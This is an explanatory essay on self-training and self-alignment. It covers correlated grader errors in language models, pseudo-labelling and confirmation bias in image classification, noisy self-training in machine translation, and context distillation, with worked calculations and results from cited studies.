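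Self-alignment methods often omit the second network. In Li and colleagues' method, the model that wrote the instructions and the model that graded the examples came from the same base model and used the same seed data, so there was no second view in Blum and Mitchell's sense.

A grader with the same weights as the model that wrote the answers catches some kinds of mistake better than others. A model may get 17 × 24 wrong on one attempt and right on the next, so the grader has a fair chance of catching the slip. If the model has learned the misconception that Napoleon was unusually short, the grader will probably approve an answer that repeats it. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 80 are right, 8 contain slips and 12 contain misconceptions. A grader that accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of the slips and every misconception keeps about 78 answers, of which 82% are right. Accuracy has barely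 risen, and nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors are misconceptions, which a student model can learn more easily than slips because they are consistent.

Using a grader from a different developer should reduce shared errors, but it may not make the errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, the figure would be 33% if mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

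A rough calculation shows how correlated errors weaken agreement as evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead both were wrong on 12% of questions (a correlation of 0.5) and chose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 9% would be wrong. Some of the measured overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would produce the same recorded error in many models. The models would then be less alike than the 60% suggests, but a grader would still wrongly accept similarly tempting answers.

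Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement to expect from the two accuracies if the models erred independently. For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.)

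Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. When a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels, it gained more if the two models differed more. This last result is close to what co-training theory would predict, because a teacher is most useful when it knows things that the student doesn't.

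Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied mainly on questions with fixed answers. For open-ended writing, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models from different developers often produced very similar ideas. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. A grader with the same habits is poorly suited to detecting that a training set is becoming monotonous, even though comparing time to a river isn't an error.

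### Can a model grade better than it writes?

Supporters of self-alignment can reply that it doesn't need independent errors. If judging a response is easier than producing a good one, as Huang and colleagues assume, a model could usefully critique its own work even though both abilities come from the same weights. Self-curation helped Li and colleagues' model, which is some evidence for this reply.

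What it requires is quite specific. Let *a* be the share of the writer's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Filtering therefore raises accuracy whenever *t* is greater than *f*, even if the grader is less accurate than the writer. Suppose the writer is right 80% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The grader's verdicts are correct only 64% of the time, yet filtering raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 12, so 92% of the accepted answers are right. The grader also rejects 40% of the right answers, but this matters little when a model can write more. A grader that accepts 90% of right and wrong answers alike gives the correct verdict 74% of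 the time but does not improve the data.

*f* determines the outcome, and developers have to measure it on the writer's own mistakes. A grader may reject 80% of the wrong answers in a public test set but accept most of the wrong answers that its own weights produce, because it rates them as plausible. Developers also have to measure *f* repeatedly. If training on the accepted answers removes the errors that the grader can detect, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it can't, so *f* rises even if the grader stays the same.

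Developers can lower *f* by giving the grader evidence that the writer didn't have. A grader that receives the result of running a program, or the document that an answer is supposed to summarise, has something closer to a second view, even if it shares the writer's weights. The Napoleon myth is much less likely to pass if the grader has a record of his height.

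## Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Researchers in image classification tried self-training without a second view or a second judge. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) trained a single neural network on labels it assigned to images during the same run. Others then studied the method on small image benchmarks for about a decade. The error rates they reported are now mainly of historical interest, but their experiments clearly show how training on its own labels can reinforce a model's mistakes.

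A classification network outputs a probability for each class. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each based on a batch of images. At each step, Lee's program took 32 labelled images and 256 unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, it used the class with the highest probability as the pseudo-label. When the image came up again, the program computed a new label from the updated network. The same network was thus both teacher and student, since its weights before each step produced the pseudo-labels used to update them.

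The network minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_m, f(x_m)\big) + \alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{m=1}^{n'} \ell\big(y'_m, f(x'_m)\big)$$

where *f* is the network, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, the first average covers the labelled images, and the second covers the unlabelled images with their pseudo-labels *y′*. The weight α was zero for the first 100 passes through the data, then rose steadily to 3 by the 600th. Lee warned that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labelled images. Later descriptions of the method usually include a confidence threshold, but Lee kept every pseudo-label and relied on this slow start.

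He tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the last column, the network first learned, without labels, to reconstruct digits from corrupted copies.

| Labelled digits | Error, labels only | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and preliminary stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89% | 16.15% | 10.49% |
| 600 | 8.57% | 5.03% | 4.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.59% | 4.30% | 3.46% |
| 3,000 | 3.72% | 2.80% | 2.69% |

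Pseudo-labels helped at every size. With 100 labels, the preliminary stage then removed about as many errors again.

### Entropy and sparse regions

Lee explained the gain with an idea from Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. If a classifier models only the probability of a label given an input, unlabelled inputs don't affect the standard likelihood, because the probabilities of the possible labels add up to one whatever the classifier predicts. Learning from unlabelled inputs therefore requires an assumption that connects inputs with labels. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little, so a good classifier should be fairly sure about most inputs.

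They measured uncertainty with entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the classes. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, 0.61 for 70/30 and 0.06 for 99/1. Their method maximises

$$C(\theta) = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *H* is the entropy and λ sets how much the unlabelled inputs count. They showed that a version of self-training is the case λ = 1, and expected smaller values to work better.

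An unlabelled input adds most to the entropy when it lies near the boundary between two classes, where the prediction is close to 50/50. Total entropy is therefore lowest when the boundary runs through a region with few inputs, such as the gap between handwritten zeros and ones. This works only if the classifier's predictions change smoothly. A very flexible classifier could be certain about every data point and switch its answer between neighbouring points, so Grandvalet and Bengio added a penalty to prevent this. As Lee expected, pseudo-labels reduced the average entropy. With 600 labelled digits, it fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on unlabelled digits and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on test digits.

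Grandvalet and Bengio tested their method on artificial data with two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. A classifier trained on the labelled points alone had an average error rate of 14.9% across 75 settings. The entropy term lowered it to 14.1%, and knowing every label would have lowered it to 10.4%. Unlabelled points helped most when the clusters overlapped little.

In another test, they ran the true boundary through the middle of each cluster, which contradicts the assumption. A rival method that modelled the clusters directly got worse as it received more unlabelled data. The entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone, because the researchers chose λ by checking predictions against labelled examples and so set it close to zero. Researchers can therefore protect the method against a false assumption, but only if they have enough labels to detect that it is false.

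### Why exact samples teach nothing

The entropy term is a deliberate push towards certainty. It is less obvious whether training on a model's own predictions pushes it anywhere by itself. Suppose the pseudo-label for an input is a random draw from the model's own probabilities. The average gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the weights, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

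The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so the probabilities cancel, leaving the derivative of their sum. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is zero.

With two classes, A and B, the model turns a raw score into a probability *p* for A. Training on one example raises the score in proportion to 1 − *p* if the label is A and lowers it in proportion to *p* if the label is B, with the step size as the multiplier. At *p* = 0.7, a label sampled from the model's prediction is A 70% of the time, which raises the score in proportion to 0.3, and B 30% of the time, which lowers it in proportion to 0.7. The average change is therefore proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

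Unlike sampled pseudo-labels, human labels can correct *p*, because their proportions don't depend on the model. If only half of the inputs that look like this one are really A, human labels change the score by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.2 on average, which moves *p* down towards the correct 50%.

The identity holds only for the average update, and only while the model being trained matches the model that produced the labels. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, note that training on a finite number of samples still moves the weights at random. He et al. derived the same identity for translation, but their system improved anyway, mainly because of random noise during training and partly because of how they chose the machine translations.

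Lee's method uses a hard label, which puts all the probability on the model's most probable class, rather than sampling a label. At *p* = 0.7, the label is therefore always A and the push is always +0.3. With a step size of 1, ten steps raise *p* from 70% to 92%, whether the input is really A or B.

Lee described his method as in effect equivalent to entropy minimisation. Both push the model towards certainty, but with different strength:

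| Probability of the favoured class | Average push from sampled labels | Push from the entropy term (λ = 1) | Push from a hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A hard label pushes hardest when the model is nearly guessing, which is one reason to discard labels below a confidence threshold.

The push also affects similar images, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 70% on seven similar photographs and 30% on three others, and that each hard label moves the scores of all ten. The seven pushes of 0.3 towards "cat" outweigh the three towards "dog", so the network comes to label all ten photographs "cat". This corrects three mistakes if all the photographs show cats, but replaces three correct predictions with wrong ones if they all show dogs.

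### What confirmation bias is

Confirmation bias occurs when a model trains on its own predictions and reinforces its own errors. The calculation above shows that it comes from the difference between the pseudo-labels and labels sampled from the model's predicted distribution. Hard labels, thresholds and entropy terms all shift the labels towards outputs the model already rates as likely, and this shift produces both the gains of self-training and its confirmation bias.

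Random label noise differs from pseudo-label error because it comes from outside the model. If an annotator sorting photographs into cats and dogs mislabels a random 20% of them, about 80% of the dogs are still labelled correctly, so most of their labels contradict a model that mistakes dogs for cats. Pseudo-labels come from the model itself, so they repeat its mistakes instead of contradicting them.

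Semantic drift, the problem with Riloff and Jones's word lists, requires a list that keeps growing. Confirmation bias can also occur with a fixed set of images and classes, as the same wrong label becomes harder to correct.

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Even a classifier trained entirely on human labels can be overconfident. If it assigns 95% confidence to its answer on every two-class question but is right on 80% of them, dividing its raw scores by about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 80% without changing any answer. Sumit and colleagues call this overall level of confidence temperature and distinguish it from discrimination, the tendency of right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Rescaling cannot in general repair discrimination. It can correct the overconfidence that confirmation bias usually causes, but it leaves the wrong answers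 unchanged.

### Five hundred labels

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. They set 5,000 aside to check progress and gave a 13-layer network the labels for either 500 or 4,000 of the remaining 45,000. The network trained on the labelled photographs for ten passes, then on all 45,000 for up to 400 passes, with new pseudo-labels after each pass.

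They used soft pseudo-labels, which keep the network's full set of probabilities. A soft label that matches the current prediction produces no gradient, so they added an entropy term to concentrate the probabilities on one class. A second term discouraged the network from assigning every photograph to the same class, which is an easy way to lower the loss early in training. The table shows the share of held-out photographs the network misclassified.

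| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled photographs per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both remedies | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Arazo and colleagues trained networks on the labelled photographs alone, and these misclassified 43.64% of test photographs when trained with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Pseudo-labels thus helped a great deal with 4,000 labels but probably did more harm than good with 500. The comparison is rough because the networks without pseudo-labels were trained with additional safeguards and tested on different photographs.

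Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% truck has a label of 0.7 dog and 0.3 truck. If the dog image was wrongly pseudo-labeled "cat", the network trains on a target of 0.7 cat instead of 1. Mixup therefore limits the effect of a wrong label, and earlier research had found that it improves calibration.

The other remedy is to increase the share of human labels in each batch. A network trained with 500 human labels would see only about one of them in a batch of 100 photographs, and only human labels can contradict its errors. Arazo and colleagues repeated labelled photographs so that each batch contained at least 16. With mixup, 8 per batch worked about as well, with an error of 13.14%, but 64 per batch raised the error to 19.40%, presumably because too few unlabelled photographs were left in each batch.

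They also tracked how certain the network was about the photographs it got wrong. Certainty rose sharply during training with pseudo-labels alone, and both remedies reduced it. This matches the hard-label calculation, although here the entropy term pushed the network towards certainty.

The remedies were not robust to a change in network design. With 500 labels, a different network had an error rate of 29.50% even when both were used, and adding noise inside the network and random colour changes to the images lowered this to 10.94%. The final version of the method included these additions and reached a test error of 8.80% with the original network. Before this, researchers had generally thought that pseudo-labelling alone could not compete with methods that train a network to give the same answer for altered copies of an image.

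### Fixed and moving thresholds

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two approaches. Their program makes two copies of each unlabelled image. One is slightly altered, by a flip or a small shift, and the other is heavily distorted. The network labels the first copy, and the program keeps the label only if its probability is at least 0.95. It then trains the network to give that label to the distorted copy:

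$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_u) \ge 0.95\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_u,\; p_\theta(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u))\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of unlabelled images in the batch, *q<sub>u</sub>* is the prediction on the slightly altered copy, *q̂<sub>u</sub>* is its hard label, 𝒜(*u*) is the distorted copy and *H* is the penalty for disagreement.

The threshold also replaced Lee's slow start. Early in training, the network rarely gives any class a probability of 95%, so few pseudo-labels get through, and more do as it improves. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07%, against 49.78% for ordinary pseudo-labelling in the same code. Among the thresholds tested, 0.95 gave the lowest error, and 0.97 and 0.99 were nearly as good. Low thresholds admitted more images but reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of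 pseudo-labels mattered more than their quantity.

But the threshold was not enough by itself. With the same threshold and a slight distortion instead of the heavy one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. The size of the push helps explain why. A label that passes the threshold pushes the network by at most 0.05 on the copy that produced it, so the network learns very little from that copy. If the network gives the same class only 60% on a distorted copy, the push is 0.40, and the network learns to recognise the object under worse conditions.

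The quality of the seed data mattered as much as it had for Yarowsky. With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% depending on the photographs and the run. Seeds that were typical of their class gave a median of 78%, and the most unusual ones left the network at 10%. (The researchers had ranked the photographs using models trained with every label, so this was an experiment and not a way to choose seeds in practice.)

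A fixed threshold applies equally to every class, although a network learns some classes faster than others. If 4,000 of 5,000 unlabelled trucks pass it but only 500 of 5,000 cats do, the network trains on eight trucks for every cat, and so sees fewer examples of the class it handles worse. Later methods therefore adjust the threshold during training. *FlexMatch* (2021) lowers it for classes in which the network still makes few confident predictions. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023), a paper about matching entries across databases, lists this adjustment among the remedies for confirmation bias, along with restarting from fresh weights in each round.

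Lowering the threshold lets in more wrong labels, so adjusting it does not remove the problem. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports tests of FlexMatch that measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. The bias was worse with fewer human labels. Adding pseudo-labels from another source, such as clustering, improved the results, especially early in training, when the network's own labels contain the most mistakes.

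### How much the unlabelled images added

Many comparisons in this field made semi-supervised methods look better than they were. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave each method, and an ordinary network trained only on labelled images, 1,000 tuning trials each. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had an error rate of 20.26%, and pseudo-labelling lowered it to 17.78%. An earlier paper had reported that another semi-supervised method lowered the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new test, that method lowered it from 20.26% to 16.37%, about a sixth of the reported gain, mostly because the ordinary network was better to begin with.

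A network trained first on ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then on the 4,000 labelled photographs had an error rate of 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method. Its error rate was still lower, at 12.91%, after the researchers removed the 252 ImageNet classes most similar to those in CIFAR-10. But training first on ImageNet failed on photographs of house numbers, where pseudo-labelling reduced the error rate from 12.83% to 7.62%. FixMatch later reached an error rate of about 4.3% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of labels and the same network design, so the critique applies more to the methods of 2018 than to their successors.

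Oliver and colleagues also objected that researchers used far more labelled images to choose settings than to train. Lee, for example, had used 1,000 labelled digits to choose settings for a network that trained on as few as 100. By a standard bound, measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires nearly 20,000 labelled images, and anyone who had that many would use most of them for training. With a realistically small set for choosing settings, Oliver and colleagues could not distinguish the methods' performance.

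Their last objection was that the unlabelled images in the benchmarks always belonged to the same classes as the labelled ones. They trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal and varied how many of the unlabelled photographs showed something else. When enough of them did, the semi-supervised methods did worse than a network trained only on the labelled photographs, although they had not retuned the methods, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. A pseudo-labeller that can assign only the six animal labels has to give one of them to a truck. If it labels the truck a horse with enough confidence to pass the threshold, the network then trains on the truck as an example of a horse.

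## Self-training in machine translation and the role of noise

An image classifier may choose from only a few labels, but a translation model has to generate a whole sentence word by word. A translation model trained on little data seldom gets every word right, so most of its pseudo-labels are partly wrong. This gave researchers reason to doubt that self-training could help with translation.

Translation researchers call self-training "forward translation." A teacher model translates real source sentences, and a student model trains on those sentences paired with the translations. Ueffing tried it in 2006 on statistical systems, Zhang and Zong in 2016 on neural ones, and both reported limited gains.

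A neural translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Suppose the teacher translates "The bank raised its rates" into German with *Ufer*, the word for the bank of a river. The encoder still reads a real English sentence, but the decoder is trained to write the wrong word. Zhang and Zong warned that machine-made targets might harm the decoder, so they froze its weights whenever they trained on synthetic pairs. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) raise the same concern in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*.

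He and colleagues tested whether bad targets do this much damage. They drew 100,000 pairs at random from an English–German training set of 3.9 million and treated the English side of the rest as unlabelled text. A model trained on the 100,000 pairs scored 15.6 BLEU. It then translated the other 3.8 million sentences, and a student, including its decoder, trained only on those translations before fine-tuning on the real pairs. After one round, the student scored 17.9 starting from random weights and 17.5 starting from the teacher's. Even before fine-tuning, it scored 16.8 and 16.5 respectively, better than the teacher whose translations it had trained on.

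### Two gaps in the zero-gradient identity

The score of 17.5 is the harder result to explain. Sampled pseudo-labels give a zero average gradient, so training should not change a student that starts with the teacher's weights. He et al. found two ways in which their procedure departed from that calculation.

They had used beam search rather than random sampling to produce the teacher's translations. Beam search extends the five most promising partial translations word by word and returns the most likely result. They had also used dropout, which sets a random 30% of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. Dropout is on during training and off during translation, so the teacher and the student were slightly different models even when they had the same weights.

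The two-class example from pseudo-labelling shows why either departure matters. If the teacher produces a word with probability *q* and the student gives it probability *p*, the average push on the student's score is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)\,p = q - p$$

If a model gives a word a probability of 70% without dropout and 60% with it, the training push toward that word is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10. If beam search picks the word 90% of the time, the push is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 even without dropout.

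He et al. switched the two off separately and together, always starting the student from the teacher's weights. They varied dropout only while the student trained on machine translations and left it on during fine-tuning.

| How the student trained on the machine's translations | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, dropout | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Sampling, dropout | 16.1 | 17.0 |
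| Beam search, no dropout | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Sampling, no dropout | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search, no dropout, noisy source sentences | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Beam search, dropout, noisy source sentences | 16.6 | 19.3 |

With sampling and no dropout, the student scored 15.5 before fine-tuning and the teacher scored 15.6, almost exactly as the identity predicts. Beam search alone added 0.3 points, and dropout alone added 0.6. After fine-tuning, removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 points and replacing beam search with sampling lowered it by 0.5, so dropout accounts for most of the gain.

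For the last two rows, He and colleagues also added noise to the student's input. The teacher translated the clean English sentence, and the student had to produce the same translation from a copy with some words deleted, masked and shuffled. This raised the score to 19.3, and after three rounds the system was more than 6 points above the original model. Paraphrasing the English by translating it into German and back worked about as well as scrambling it. The amount of noise mattered a good deal. A moderate amount worked best, and they knew of no way to choose it except by trial.

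The noisy inputs made almost no difference before fine-tuning (16.6 against 16.5). They helped only after the student trained on real pairs, which suggests that noise mainly gives the student a better starting point for learning from human translations.

### How smoothing corrects some errors and spreads others

He and colleagues' explanation is that noise forces a model to give similar outputs for similar inputs. They tested this by training a small network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99, a task small enough to map completely. The network learned from 250 sums, labelled 4,000 more itself, and was tested on 5,000. For input noise, they shuffled the order of the two numbers.

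| | Variation between neighbouring sums | Difference when the two numbers swap places | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 labelled sums only | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Self-training | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Noisy self-training | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The first column is the standard deviation of the network's answers over a three-by-three block of neighbouring sums, averaged over all 10,000. A perfect adder would score about 1.2 and a network that always answered 99 would score 0, so lower is better only down to about 1.2.

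Suppose the teacher answers 41 + 27 correctly with 68 but gives 58 for 27 + 41. With shuffling, the student sees both orders paired with both answers, so it can't fit the teacher exactly and has to compromise. If most of the teacher's answers to neighbouring sums are right, they pull the student's answer towards 68. If most are too low, they pull it towards 58, and a correct answer becomes a wrong one. He and colleagues found cases of both kinds when they mapped the errors. They concluded that smoothing by itself does not guarantee an improvement, although fine-tuning afterwards benefited from it on every dataset they tried. If the teacher answers 58 for both orders, shuffling creates no conflicting answers.

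Smoothing also needs many inputs. Applying the noisy procedure to the 100,000 English sentences that already had translations, with the machine's translations as targets, raised the score only from 15.6 to 16.0. The score reached 16.6 with 100,000 new sentences and 19.3 with 3.8 million.

Another variant gave a result that goes against the intuition behind freezing the decoder. Pairing the scrambled versions of those 100,000 sentences with the real human translations lowered the score to 11.3. The paper suggests that machine translations are simpler and easier to fit, while human translations of garbled sentences are too hard for a student with little data to learn.

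Filtering mattered less than the order of training. He and colleagues ran three rounds of noisy self-training with paraphrase as the noise. They compared keeping every machine translation with keeping the most confident 2.5 million in the first round, 3 million in the second and all 3.8 million in the third.

| | All translations kept | Most confident translations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations first, then real pairs | 21.8 | 21.6 |
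| Both mixed together | 18.8 | 20.0 |

The filter helped only when the two kinds of data were mixed. Training on real pairs last can apparently undo much of the harm that a filter would have prevented. The filter was mild and never removed more than about a third of the translations, so the comparison doesn't rule out a gain from a stricter one.

Noisy self-training also helped in other settings. With all 3.9 million real pairs and 20 million extra English sentences, it raised the score from 28.3 to 29.3. On English to Nepali, the score rose from 4.8 to 6.5. The resulting model was still a very poor translator, but its teacher was far less accurate than the usual advice recommends.

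### Noisy Student

At about the same time, researchers at Google reached a similar conclusion about image classification. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher model on the 1.3 million labelled images of ImageNet and used it to label 300 million others. They then trained a student model, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets. The teacher labelled clean images with dropout off, while the student trained on distorted images with dropout on and whole layers skipped at random.

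After three rounds, the largest network classified 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained on the labelled images alone. On a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

Xie and colleagues used soft labels and measured how much the noise contributed. With 1.3 million unlabelled images, a mid-sized network scored 83.3% without self-training, 83.9% with the full method and 83.2% when the student was trained on those images without noise. With 130 million, the scores were 84.0%, 85.1% and 84.3%. Xie and colleagues attribute the small gain without noise, from 84.0% to 84.3%, to randomness in the training process. Adding noise to the teacher lowered accuracy because it made the labels worse.

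They did filter, but they used a confidence threshold of only 0.3, mostly to remove images that belonged to none of ImageNet's thousand classes. Such images had also caused problems for Oliver and colleagues' animal classifiers. They also found that training on real and machine-made labels together worked better than training on them in sequence, the opposite of the result for translation. Mixing in machine-made labels may have done less harm here because the teacher was far more accurate than a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs, but neither group tested this explanation.

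### Forward translation with 46 million sentences

Bogoychev and Sennrich tested forward translation at a scale closer to that of a working system. They added 46.1 million French news sentences, machine-translated into English, to 35.8 million real sentence pairs. On the full news test sets from six years, the better of their two forward-translation systems beat the model trained without synthetic data in only one year. However, scores often rose on the sentences originally written in French.

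They also had four native English speakers rate translations from 1 to 5. On sentences first written in French, the raters gave the forward-translation system 3.60 for fluency, against 3.87 for the model without synthetic data. Ratings for preserving the meaning were close, at 4.10 and 4.18. The raters often disagreed about fluency, but the difference between the systems was far larger than chance would explain. Zhang and Zong feared this kind of damage, since a decoder trained on machine-written English learns to write less fluent English.

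But Bogoychev and Sennrich sampled their translations at random, mixed them with the real pairs and did not describe scrambling the source sentences. In He and colleagues' experiments, each of these choices scored lower than the alternative. Bogoychev and Sennrich's result is therefore stronger evidence against plain forward translation than against the noisy version with fine-tuning.

Their experiment on Estonian shows how much plain forward translation depends on the teacher's quality. A teacher that scored 15 BLEU left the student about 2 points worse than a model with no synthetic data, and one that scored 17 left it about 1 point better. Forward translation has remained in use mainly in combination with other methods. Bogoychev and Sennrich cite large-scale experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2019, in which a mixture of forward and back-translated text did better than either alone.

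### A teacher that sees a prompt

A language model that trains on all of its own sampled answers is like He and colleagues' student trained without dropout, so the teacher and student have to differ in some other way. One way is to train only on the best answers. Another is to give the teacher a prompt that the student doesn't get.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this as context distillation. Their prompt *C* consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all. They trained a copy of the model to predict text *X* without the prompt in the way the original predicted it with the prompt:

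$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where *p*₀ is the original model, *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the copy and *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how far the second set of predictions is from the first. This is different from training on the text of the prompt. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the original model expects 64 next, and so does a copy trained this way. A model fine-tuned on the list itself would not start by expecting 64.

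In the earlier formula, the prompt raises *q*. If the model gives a polite answer 70% of the time without the prompt and 95% with it, the push starts at +0.25 and shrinks to zero as the student reaches 95%.

The distilled model produced about as little toxic text as the prompted one, but people who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, tested distillation on ten language tasks whose instructions were given only to the teacher. The teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before training, when it had no indication of the task, and 34.7 afterwards, closing about three-quarters of the gap. In a second test, the teacher also received explanations of why sample answers were right or wrong, and the student tended to gain most on the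 tasks where these explanations had helped the teacher.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to self-alignment when they built the assistant Dromedary, described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wrote sixteen principles, such as being candid about what one doesn't know, and five worked examples of applying them. With the principles and examples in view, a base model with 65 billion weights wrote its own questions and answered them, first noting which principles applied. The researchers then removed the principles, examples and notes, and fine-tuned the same base model on 258,878 of the resulting question-answer pairs. The whole process used fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. On a test of picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, accuracy rose from 77% to 85%.

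Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model also beat the base model with the prompt. This is surprising, because a student that copies its teacher perfectly can only equal it. Snell and colleagues describe the prompted teacher's score as generally an upper bound, and *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) treats it as the method's theoretical limit. But Dromedary's researchers also filtered out low-quality answers and had the model write with settings that favoured its likelier words. Pure distillation does neither, and both also separate teacher from student, so the result doesn't show that the prompt alone can lift a student above its teacher.

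### How far the parallel holds

Noise breaks the identity by lowering *p*, because it makes the student's task harder, whereas a prompt raises *q* by helping the teacher. Xie and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast between their method and Data Distillation, which strengthens the teacher by combining its predictions on several altered copies of an image.

In both cases a larger gap is not always better. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a recent variant in which the student writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a frozen copy of the same model, shown extra information, scores each word. They varied the extra information from a full worked solution down to a short hint about the type of problem. The full solution produced the largest gap between teacher and student in models of all three sizes. In the two larger models, however, the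 best short hint, of no more than about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points. In the smallest model the full solution was slightly ahead. These are peak scores, mostly from single runs, so the ranking of the hints is uncertain, but the results are some evidence that the size of the gap does not predict how much a student learns.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested whether the gains came from the extra information the teacher sees. They trained a small model with a teacher that saw a polished solution, and again with a teacher that saw only the problem. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points with the solution and 1.8 without it. It rose by 1.7 with a teacher that saw the answer to a different problem. Even without the right solution, the teacher helped because it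 scored in a mode meant for reasoning at length before answering, while the student answered directly. The 1.3 points that the solution added were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the students also reasoned at length during training, so that the reference solution became the main difference between them and the teacher, accuracy fell instead of rising, though the length of the responses and the share of each that the teacher scored also changed.

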